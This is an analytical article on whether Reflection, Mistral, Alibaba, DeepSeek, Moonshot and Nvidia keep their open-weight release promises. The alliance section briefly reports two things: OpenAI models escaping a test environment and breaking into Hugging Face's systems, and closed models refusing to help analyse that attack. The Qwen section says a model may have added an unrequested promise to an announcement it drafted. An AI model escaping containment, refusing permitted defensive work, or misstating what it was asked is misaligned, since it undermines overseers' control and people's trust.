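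The delay doesn't seem to have hurt its fundraising. In spring 2026, when Reflection still had no public model, investors reportedly put in another $2.5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $25 billion, about three times the October figure. Here again, the benefit of the promise came before any model release. Investors can punish a company by refusing to fund the next round, but they want a return, and they would have little reason to insist on open models if closed ones looked more profitable.

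### Beam

Reflection announced the model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reported that the company would publish the weights later that month under Apache 2.0, along with a technical report with its safety results. Like Mistral, Reflection set the deadline while it was still testing the model, but it also named the licence, which Mistral had not done.

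Reflection published the weights under the promised licence eleven days later, a day after Meta released Muse Spark Open. The release also included code templates for fine-tuning the model and tools for measuring how fine-tuning changes its abilities and safeguards, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). Reflection kept the pretraining data private, as it had said in 2025 that it would.

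Reflection therefore kept its October promise in full. It fell short of its larger ambition, since FutureSearch placed Beam tenth among open-weight models. Antonoglou had called the top position a hope, so this isn't a broken promise, but anyone who invested in "frontier open intelligence" had reason to expect more. Reflection has already begun training a successor, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026).

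Beam's Apache 2.0 license allows anyone to host the model. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that partners such as the hosting company Baseten set their own prices. Reflection's own hosted service was free at launch. The company's income is supposed to come from large companies that build on its models and from governments that want AI systems under their own control.

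*Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Reflection already has deals with several US government agencies. FutureSearch lists an agreement covering 17 national laboratories, agreements with the Pentagon, and a planned data centre in South Korea, but describes them all as memoranda without a price. Its central forecast is that Reflection will have annual revenue of $60 million by the end of 2027. The SpaceX lease costs roughly $150 million a month, so a year's revenue would pay for about 12 days.

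Reflection can offer a permissive licence partly because it has no hosting income to protect. Mistral was in the same position in 2023 and also chose Apache 2.0. If Reflection's hosted service becomes an important source of revenue, it will face the same temptation to keep other hosts out.

### If the company is sold or changes its business

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was discussing investing more in Reflection or buying it outright. Business Standard's *Nvidia in talks to deepen investment in or acquire AI startup Reflection* adds that Nvidia had already invested $800 million and might instead hire Reflection's staff and license its technology. Turing Post later reported that the talks had not led to a deal.

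None of these deals would affect Beam, which is already public, but they could stop later models from being released openly. A buyer would not have made the 2025 promise itself, and would have little reason to keep a promise made in a blog post. Its own business would matter more. Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run, so it might publish Reflection's models more readily than Reflection would on its own. A company that sells access to closed models would have an incentive to keep them private.

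The most awkward case would be another company hiring Reflection's staff. Reflection would still exist and its promise would still be on its website, but the people who could build the next model would work elsewhere. Nobody would have announced a change of policy, and the promise would never formally expire because it has no date.

Reflection also depends on machines leased from SpaceX, which owns xAI, a competitor. After the first three months, either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX did so, Reflection would quickly have to find other machines or money, and it could raise money by selling exclusive access to its best model.

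Mistral looks less likely to be sold soon. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. But it has already changed its revenue model without changing owners. It closed its best models when it started selling API access and later reopened them, and nothing stops it from closing them again.

Mistral and Reflection could stop releasing open weights and still sell customers much of the independence they promise. A bank that wants to keep its data on its own computers needs a copy of the model, but it doesn't need everyone else to have one. Mistral sold Medium 3 this way, without releasing the weights to the public. Reflection could do the same for governments, some of which might prefer it. Open weights are therefore less essential to either business than its advertising suggests. Publishing them mainly helps attract developers' attention,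 which both companies need most while they are behind their competitors.

### The model after next

Both companies kept their October promises on time. Mistral gave itself 25 days and Reflection 26, and each already had a working model. As with Musk's one-week deadlines, the companies had almost certainly already decided to publish when they made the promises.

A company has far more time to change its mind about a model it promises to release in two years than about one it promises in three weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that each week there is a 1% chance of an event that makes the company want to keep the model closed, such as a new owner or an unexpectedly good result. The chance of at least one such event is about 3% over three weeks and about 65% over two years.

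The same reasoning limits what observers can learn from the October releases. A company that planned to close its later models would still have good reason to release a finished model on schedule, because it had already announced the model and wanted the publicity. Suppose 95% of companies with a lasting commitment to openness would keep such a promise, and 90% of other companies would too. An observer who was 50% confident of a company's commitment should then be about 51% confident after seeing it keep the promise.

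The licence and the tools are slightly better evidence, because letting rivals host a model for free means giving up possible revenue. On this evidence Reflection looks more committed, but it has released only one model. Mistral has a longer but mixed record. When it released Large 4, Mistral wrote that it was committed to building the world's most capable models "and releasing them openly", but it named no model, date or licence. It had made a similar commitment about the strongest open models in September 2023, and by December its best model was closed.

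## Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot: the record of three Chinese companies

OpenAI, Meta and Mistral have had to compete with free models from China, whose makers differ greatly from one another in how they handle promises. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, said in early 2025 that it would release two of its best models as open-weight models, but it did not. DeepSeek, a laboratory founded in 2023 by the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng, makes few promises but releases models steadily. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announces release dates and meets them, but since July 2026 its licence has required most companies that host its models to sign an agreement with it first.

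### QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max

Alibaba's models are called Qwen, and the strongest in each generation is usually labelled Max. Alibaba launched Qwen2.5-Max as a closed model in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. On 24 February it previewed QwQ-Max, a version of Qwen2.5-Max that reasons at length before answering. In the announcement, Alibaba's Qwen team wrote that it planned to open both models "soon" under the Apache 2.0 licence, but gave no date. TestingCatalog (2025) reported this as a confirmed plan.

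QwQ-Max-Preview generated the announcement, and Alibaba published the model's reasoning alongside it. In that reasoning, the model refers to a request to mention the opening of QwQ-Max and some smaller models, but not to a request to mention the opening of Qwen2.5-Max. The model may have added the promise to open Qwen2.5-Max on its own, or it may not have repeated all of its instructions. Either way, Alibaba published the text as its own, and developers were entitled to rely on it.

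Alibaba did release QwQ-32B, the smaller model it had named in the same post, in March 2025 under Apache 2.0. In *QwQ-32B*, Willison relayed the claim that the model performed comparably to R1, which is about 20 times larger.

Alibaba did not release the weights of either large model. The best evidence is its statement in August 2026 that it was releasing a Max-class model openly "for the first time". It had promised both models "soon", which is vague but can't mean 21 months, so both promises have lapsed.

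Alibaba has a fair excuse for not opening QwQ-Max, which it seems never to have finished. In April 2025 it replaced the model with Qwen3, a new generation with open versions of up to 235 billion parameters under the Apache 2.0 license, so few developers probably still wanted QwQ-Max. The excuse doesn't apply to Qwen2.5-Max, which customers were already using when Alibaba promised to open it.

### Which Qwen models Alibaba opened

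Since then, Alibaba has usually published its small and medium-sized models and kept the largest one for its cloud business.

| Model | First available | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | No | – |
| QwQ-Max | 24 February 2025, as a preview | No | – |
| Qwen3, up to 235 billion parameters | April 2025 | Same day | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | No | – |
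| Qwen3.5, up to 397 billion parameters | 16 February 2026 | Same day | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Mid-2026 | No | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, without image input | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | No | – |

Alibaba became less open in the first half of 2026, judging by the list of releases that Qwen keeps on GitHub. In February and early March it published eight Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 397 billion parameters. In April it published two Qwen3.6 models, neither with more than 35 billion. The list has no Qwen3.7 models, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* confirms that the strongest model of that generation was closed. In July, this trend suggested that Alibaba would give up on large open models.

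Alibaba still publishes more open-weight models than any other company in this comparison. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* cites Alibaba's count of more than 460 open models. Alibaba failed to keep its promises only for its top models, where it had the most to lose by releasing the weights.

### Does Qwen3.8-Max have open weights?

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights the following week, according to Quartz (2026). Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* called the plan a change of business strategy. Reports have since disagreed about whether the model is open.

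Alibaba published the weights behind Qwen3.8-Max on 12 August, within the promised week, but named them Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, after the model's 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. The two names have caused confusion because no download is called Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen explains on the download page that Qwen3.8-Max is the hosted version, which is based on these weights and has more features.

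Unlike the hosted model, the downloadable one handles text but not images, has no built-in tools, and always reasons before answering, which makes quick answers slower and more expensive. The benchmark results on the download page are for Qwen3.8-Max, so a company that runs the weights itself can't be sure of getting the same scores.

The licence is another step back from Apache 2.0. According to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026), it sets a $50 million revenue threshold for businesses that sell access to models or offer coding assistants. Alibaba sells model access and a coding product called Qoder, so the clause applies to its competitors. Two days after releasing the large model, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on consumer hardware, under plain Apache 2.0.

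Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on time, and they are open in the sense that most developers care about. But the company had promised the weights of its flagship and released a version with fewer abilities, so it kept the promise only in part.

Three months later, Alibaba again kept its flagship model closed. Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November, is available only through Alibaba's services. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) quotes the press release as promising that "open-weight, smaller-scale models from the Qwen4 series will soon be released", without names, sizes, a licence or a date. This time the wait was 18 days. On 4 December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen4 model designed to run on users' own machines. It has 35 billion parameters, about a seventieth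 as many as Qwen4-Max.

### DeepSeek's reasons and its release record

Liang explained DeepSeek's policy in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication 暗涌 (Waves), before most people outside China had heard of the company. He argued that secrecy gives only a brief advantage when a technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI's decision to keep its models closed had not stopped others from catching up. He thought the lasting value was in a team that keeps learning, so DeepSeek lost little by publishing. Publishing also helped with recruitment, he said, because engineers enjoy seeing others follow their work. He said DeepSeek would not turn to closed models, since it was more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first.

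This is a general declaration, but Liang's reasons make it more believable than most. If he is right, DeepSeek would gain little by keeping a finished model closed. His argument is stronger for research ideas than for sales. Even if the ideas behind a DeepSeek model spread quickly anyway, releasing its weights lets other companies host it and keep the income.

DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but banned certain harmful uses. It released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs. It kept the MIT licence for its main models through V3.2 in December 2025. These were generally the best models DeepSeek offered, and it usually published the weights within days of putting them into service.

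V4 followed as a preview in April 2026 and supported Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. It was probably the largest open model in the world until July, based on a Moonshot chart in *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* that shows an open DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3.

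The clearest example of a model DeepSeek held back is R1-Lite, a small reasoning model. DeepSeek put a preview of it online in November 2024 and said open models were coming soon. It never released R1-Lite's weights, but two months later it released those of the much stronger R1. Strictly speaking, DeepSeek substituted one model for another, though the people who had been waiting probably didn't object.

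### The inference code for Huawei chips

An open model is useful only to people who can afford to run it. The cost depends heavily on the inference code, the software that runs a trained model on particular chips. Most of this code is written for Nvidia's chips, which US export rules make hard to obtain in China. Liang said in the 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

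In April 2025, DeepSeek said it would not publish its inference code as it stood because the code had diverged from the public project it started from and depended on internal systems, and the company had too few people to maintain a public version. It offered to share individual improvements instead. On 30 September 2026 it released programming tools for Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. On 1 December it went beyond its 2025 offer and published a version of DeepInfer, the code that runs its own service, for those chips.

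DeepSeek's inference code is already serving large numbers of users of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. DeepSeek also disclosed that each Huawei card earns it 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. A card busy all year at that rate would bring in about $154,000. Rival hosts can now try to earn the same with the code, which has an Apache 2.0 licence, but they would still need to add several components, such as load balancing, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*.

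Publishing this code is better evidence of commitment than a statement of principle, because a company that planned to make its money from exclusive access would not show competitors how to serve its models cheaply. But DeepSeek also benefits, because it depends on Huawei's chips and the shared software for those chips will improve as more companies use them. Outsiders need V4.1 Flash's weights as well as this code to run the model, so DeepSeek has presumably published those too.

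### Moonshot and the Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and it attracted so little interest that the company decided to open later generations, according to the newsletter Interconnected. In July 2025 it published Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence. The modification required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". Moonshot used much the same terms for K2 Thinking that November. Digital Applied (2026) reported that Moonshot published another model, K2.7-Code, for programming, on the day of the announcement in June 2026.

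Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and sold access to it before releasing the weights. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised the full weights "by July 27, 2026". It attached no conditions but didn't name a licence. It also put up a countdown page on Hugging Face, where 230 people had signed up for the release with less than two days to go. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and parts of the software it uses to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

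The K3 licence, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* prints in full, has a surprising new clause on "Model as a Service" businesses. A company that runs such a business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Three months later, Mistral's licence defined these businesses in nearly the same way.

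Under the clause, whether a company needs an agreement depends on its other business as well as on how it uses K3. A supermarket chain could put K3 in its shopping app without an agreement, but a large cloud company that resells models would need one for the same app. Internal use is exempt for all companies.

Large products must still display the model's name, unless they use K3 through Moonshot or a host it has certified. This gives large customers that don't want to display "Kimi K3" a reason to choose a certified host.

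The licence contains no percentage and doesn't mention sharing revenue, though many people describe it as a revenue-sharing licence. Interconnected calls it a good bet that Moonshot gets a share through the separate agreements, which is plausible, but those agreements are private. It also calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", since nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. And it points out that relying on contracts carries a risk for Moonshot, because the US government could block a contract with a Chinese company more easily than it could stop Americans from downloading a file.

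Moonshot released K3 as an open-weight model on the promised day. But a hosting company that had read the promise and remembered K2's licence would have expected to offer the model freely, and would have learned that it couldn't only when the weights came out.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot put a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its paid service on 23 October 2026. At launch, it said it planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November, as The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported. It published them on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The two conditions in K3's licence, for hosts and for large products, also apply to the new model.

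Moonshot also dealt with a safety concern without delaying or withholding the model. It removed data related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training to make the model less useful to hackers. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the problems, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the restriction. The reduction is modest, and someone with the weights could try to train the ability back in. But the model Moonshot published seems to be the one it sells, unlike Alibaba's in August, so this promise counts as fully kept.

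Moonshot published K2.7-Code's weights at once, but took 11 days to publish K3's and 12 to publish K3.1 Pro's. It said it used the wait for K3 to work with hosting partners on technical details. The wait also let it sell the model without competition while public interest was highest.

### Why Chinese companies open their models

Observers usually give five reasons why Chinese companies publish or withhold weights: foreign distrust, scarce chips, domestic competition, government policy and investor pressure. All five are plausible, but some explain the timing of the releases better than others.

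Many foreign companies will not send sensitive data to a service that a Chinese company controls, but much of this objection disappears if they can run the model on their own machines or rent it from a host they trust. This probably explains why Chinese companies publish more of their strongest models than American companies do. It can't explain why Alibaba released a flagship openly in August 2026 but kept the next one closed in November, since foreign companies didn't become more trusting in between. It is consistent with Alibaba holding back the most of the three, because Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max from data centres in Singapore and Virginia and so can at least offer foreign customers a service outside China.

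A company that lacks the chips to serve all its potential users loses less by letting others host its models. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot had already announced the date for opening K3, so that shortage can't have caused the decision, but the company presumably knew how little capacity it had when it made the promise. Alibaba again differs because it owns China's leading cloud business and has less need of other hosts.

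The domestic competition explanation fits Alibaba's behaviour best. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese technology companies released many cheap AI services after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba promised to open QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max five weeks after DeepSeek released R1, and promised to open Qwen3.8-Max one week after Moonshot published K3's weights.

But in November it kept Qwen4-Max closed, 12 days after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, so a rival's open release doesn't always lead Alibaba to open its own best model. Alibaba's position had changed by then. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that one widely used index ranked the August model second among open models, whereas Alibaba's own charts put Qwen4-Max slightly ahead of K3.1 Pro on a programming test, 75.7 to 75.5. Perhaps Alibaba opens its best model when it is behind and keeps it closed when it thinks it is ahead. Two releases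 are too few to establish that, and the closed Qwen3.7-Max was not obviously ahead of its rivals.

**Government policy.** In July 2026, President Xi Jinping committed China's AI industry to open source in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Moonshot announced K3 the same week, as Interconnects' *Kimi K3* points out. The city government of Beijing then publicised K3 as the world's largest open-source language model. Such approval makes openness safer for a Chinese company and probably helps it in dealings with officials.

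It doesn't seem to compel anyone. DeepSeek and Moonshot had adopted open weights long before the speech, and Alibaba closed its flagship four months after it. The government may even make open releases harder. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that in October the government made proposals covering some AI tools for malware and for finding software flaws. Such a rule could give companies a legal reason to withhold models, or at least to weaken them before release, as Moonshot did.

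Commentators often predict that Chinese AI companies will close their models once they go public and have to show profits. None of these three companies has tested the prediction yet. Alibaba has been listed since 2014 and has released both open and closed models as a public company. Moonshot is still private, though Mint reports that it may list in Hong Kong in early 2027, was recently valued at about $50 billion and aims to reach $2 billion in annualised income by the end of 2026. Z.ai, another Beijing company, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was still publishing the weights of strong models that summer.

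The prospect of a listing may already have affected Moonshot, however. In July 2026, with a listing in prospect, the company introduced the hosting clause and began selling models before publishing them. Investors have no need to make a company close its models if it can charge other hosts for them. Moonshot's commitment to open weights will face a harder test if it lists and then finishes a model that it could sell at a high price as the only provider.

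### Promising little or promising much

Alibaba's statements have become more reliable since 2025, mainly because it now promises less. In February 2025 it said, without setting a date, that it would release the weights of its two best models, and it released neither. In August 2026 it promised to release one named model the following week, and it delivered most of what it had described. In November it promised only smaller models and published one within three weeks. A developer should therefore give considerable weight to a specific Alibaba promise about the coming week and almost none to a vague one about its best model.

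DeepSeek rarely announces weights before they are ready. In February 2025 it said it would publish five pieces of software over the following week, and it did. Otherwise its credibility rests on its past releases, which are good evidence because it has repeatedly given away models it could have sold exclusively.

The disadvantage for developers is that they get no notice, so they can't plan a product around the next DeepSeek model the way they could around K3 for 11 days. If DeepSeek kept that model closed, they would also have little to hold the company to beyond what Liang told an interviewer in 2024.

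## Nvidia's spending and the July 2026 industry letter

In July 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations, including much of the American technology industry, signed an open letter within ten days praising open weights. Signing did not oblige any of them to publish a model, whereas DeepSeek publishes a great deal while promising little. Nvidia signed the letter, and its chief executive promoted it in his first post on X. The company also spends money on open models, so its public support can be compared with its spending.

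### What the letter asks of Washington

The original three-page version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 eight days earlier, and the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open models. The signatories wrote about American competitiveness and, as Fortune (2026) noted, did not mention China or Moonshot. They argued that open weights let small businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them.

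The signatories asked the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also asked it not to confuse distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, with theft. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, was surprised only by this last request. The signatories made an exception for "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they think targeted laws and contracts should deal with. OpenAI and Google would probably not have signed without this exception, since their models are among those people most want to copy.

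The letter addresses all of these requests to the government. No signatory committed to releasing anything. The letter doesn't specify a model, licence or date, and it has no procedure for dealing with a company that signs and then closes its models. The policy position is also loose, since a company that signed in July could support a restriction the following year and say that it was no longer premature.

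The signatories also recommended that organisations use efficient, specialised models for most work, "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". Companies that give away small models and sell their best ones, such as OpenAI with gpt-oss and Google with its small Gemma models, can agree with that without changing what they do.

### Who signed

The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Reflection, IBM, Palantir, Dell, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI, which both offer mostly closed models, joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) adds Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX. It also includes Uber, Spotify, DoorDash and Zoom, which are not expected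 to publish a frontier model. The list does not include Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, Reflection and xAI's parent company all signed. Reflection went on to publish its best model under Apache 2.0 in October, while xAI was already five months late with Grok 3. Nobody could have told the two apart from their signatures alone. In terms of Spence's job market model, signing was an equally easy signal for sincere and insincere companies to send, and both kinds did.

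OpenAI's signature is particularly hard to interpret. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a position that set them against researchers, start-ups and advocates of open models. OpenAI was also reportedly lobbying in private for restrictions on Chinese open models. It may have changed its mind, but it more likely saw no conflict in signing because the letter demands so little.

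### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July, the Monday after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that share open tools and models for defending computer systems. Earlier that month, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because the material looked dangerous. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, as Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* recounts.

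StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not members. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Amazon. VKTR found little in the announcement about governance, including how members with competing interests would coordinate.

Membership requires a little more than a signature, because members are supposed to contribute something, and several have. Mistral published the weights of Shieldstral, a small model that checks content for safety, under Apache 2.0 on the day of a members' event in August. Microsoft, Cisco and Uber contributed security tools. But most of the contributions are software, and a company can share a security tool for years without releasing the weights of a model it sells.

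The launch announcement's only statement about weights was that SpaceXAI "plans to open source the weights of the Grok line of models". This seems to include every Grok model, which goes beyond Musk's promise about Grok 3, but it has no date, licence or order of release. It probably shouldn't change estimates of when xAI will publish the weights.

### Why Anthropic refused to sign

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his reasons on the day the alliance launched. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

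Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether anyone publishes the weights makes no difference to this risk, he argued, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His secondary worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Open weights could make this worse, because nobody can monitor the users or withdraw the model. But banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, he wrote, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

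He instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed with their argument that wide access helps defenders and makes safeguards easier to develop, and thought the reverse at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might quickly help somebody weaponise a virus, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. The Hugging Face incident supports the signatories on cybersecurity, but it is one case and is not evidence about viruses.

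Critics have accused Anthropic of protecting its business. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. Amodei replied that a ban would shield American companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. His statement about bans is consistent with the rest of his position, but two of his measures, chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, would still reduce the supply of open models by slowing the Chinese companies that publish most of the strong ones. Testing might also stop some open releases.

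Amodei did not promise to release any weights, and his refusal had a downside for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that the company's idiosyncrasies had strained its relations with developers, policymakers and partners as it prepared to go public. Because refusing had this downside, his statement is probably better evidence of what Anthropic believes than the signatures are of what Google and OpenAI believe. Developers also learned from it that they shouldn't wait for an open version of Claude.

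### Sullivan's forecast

At the end of July, the journalist Mark Sullivan dismissed most of this as talk. In Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models*, he wrote that Zuckerberg's Wall Street Journal opinion article that week showed "how cheap advocacy and good intentions can be". He thought Meta had largely given up on open models and that its Muse Spark models were unlikely to become open "anytime soon". His reason was that frontier models are extremely expensive, and investors in closed laboratories will not get the returns they want if the product is free to everyone. He named Andreessen Horowitz and Amazon among those investors, and both had signed the letter or were about to.

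Less than two weeks later, Meta promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and it published them in October, about two and a half months after the column. The forecast was wrong, and Sullivan had been too confident that closed models were becoming inevitable.

The rest of his argument holds up better. Meta opened the model only after it had launched a stronger one, and larger companies still need Meta's permission to sell access to it. He had written that he would remain sceptical until new business models appeared, and such licences may be one.

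The October release also doesn't show that the July advocacy was informative. OpenAI signed the same letter as Meta but had released no successor to gpt-oss as of early November. Meta's specific promise on 10 August was better evidence. Sullivan would have done well to revise his forecast then, but he was right not to rely on an opinion article in July.

### What Nvidia disclosed about the $26 billion

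In 2026 WIRED and other outlets reported that Nvidia planned to spend about $26 billion on open-weight models over several years, but Nvidia's accounts do not contain a budget of that size for open models. Spending that much would be far better evidence of commitment than any letter.

The figure probably comes from the accounts for the quarter ending October 26, 2025. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* lists $26.0 billion in "multi-year cloud service agreements", up from $12.6 billion three months earlier. These are contracts to rent computing power from cloud companies, some of which bought their chips from Nvidia. Nvidia said the agreements were meant to support its research and development and DGX Cloud, its service offering computing power to customers. It didn't mention open models there. *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a summary of the formal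 quarterly report, lists the same $26 billion as a cloud commitment.

In its report for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) put the total at $30 billion. It expected to pay $6 billion in the rest of that financial year, $7 billion in each of the next two, and the remaining $10 billion after that. It said it would use the capacity "primarily" for research and development, and that the capacity "may be reduced or terminated", so the commitment is not fixed. By July the total had fallen to $29 billion, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*.

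In August 2026, Nvidia explicitly connected its cloud agreements and data centre leases with open models. Colette Kress, then its finance chief, said in remarks quoted by Jon Peddie Research that they were for designing and testing chips, networking products and whole systems, as well as for open models and self-driving vehicle software. Nvidia has not disclosed how much of the money goes to open models.

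If a quarter of the April total went to open models, Nvidia would be spending about $7.5 billion on computing power for them over about six years, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. The one-quarter share is only an illustrative guess. The true spending could be much lower. It could also be higher, because the cloud agreements leave out salaries and Nvidia's own machines. For comparison, Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on all research and development in the year to January 2026, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

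Nvidia could afford even the full $26 billion more easily than any other company in this comparison. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so it takes in $26 billion in about three weeks. Nvidia never promised to spend that amount on open models, so it could spend a tenth of it without breaking its word.

### The Nemotron models

The models Nvidia has published are better evidence than the cloud agreements. Nvidia introduced the third generation of Nemotron, its main family of open language models, in December 2025 and published the smallest model, Nano (about 30 billion parameters), the same day. Super (about 120 billion) followed in March 2026. Nvidia also publishes Cosmos and GR00T for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, BioNeMo for medicine and biology, and Alpamayo for self-driving vehicles.

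According to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, all these families come with open weights, datasets and training techniques, whereas Reflection and Meta kept their training data private. With Nvidia's data and methods, an outsider can study how training produced a model's behaviour, and a well-funded one could train a similar model. A company that wanted to sell its models as exclusive products would have strong reason not to release them.

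Businesses use Nvidia's Nemotron models. The security company CrowdStrike is adapting Nemotron Nano to investigate cyberattacks, and Nvidia reported in August 2026 that leading Japanese companies and research institutions were building specialised models with Nemotron. But Chinese companies, not Nvidia, make the strongest open models. Nvidia has kept publishing models, but it has not yet had to decide whether to give away one that customers would pay a great deal to use.

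### Why a chip seller gives models away

Economists call two products complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with printers and ink. AI models and the chips that run them are complements, so a company that sells chips gains when models are free.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 firms are considering an AI assistant that needs $40,000 worth of chips a year. Twenty of them would pay up to $120,000 a year for the chips and model together, and the other 80 would pay up to $60,000. If the only good model is closed and its maker charges $60,000 a year, the assistant costs $100,000, and 20 firms buy it. Chip sales are $800,000. If an equally good model is free, the assistant costs $40,000, all 100 firms buy it, and chip sales rise to $4 million. If half of the additional $3.2 million is profit, the chip seller could spend up to $1.6 million a year on training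 the free model without losing money.

Nvidia describes its own policy similarly, writing in its annual report that it had accelerated the release of its open models "in support of market development". Its commercial interest explains why it also publishes datasets and methods, since every company that trains a model with them needs chips.

The example leaves out what the closed-model maker does with its money. The maker loses $1.2 million in sales when the free model arrives. If it would have spent all of that on chips, the chip seller's additional sales fall from $3.2 million to $2 million. This matters to Nvidia because the closed laboratories are among its largest sources of demand. GfxSpeak reports that Nvidia has committed credit support of up to $105 billion for a single OpenAI campus in Ohio, about four times the $26 billion that the press attributed to open models. Nvidia would therefore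 like open models to be good enough to spread AI widely, but it has reason not to want them to ruin OpenAI. Its statement at the alliance's launch that the world needs both open and closed models is probably sincere.

### Does self-interest make Nvidia more reliable?

Nvidia's motive makes its support for open weights more believable, at least for now, because a company that profits from publishing models has a financial reason to keep doing it. Meta's reason in 2024, that giving Llama away cost it little, lasted only until it began to sell models. Data centre products brought in 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, so its business would have to change a great deal before exclusive access to a model mattered as much to it as chip sales do.

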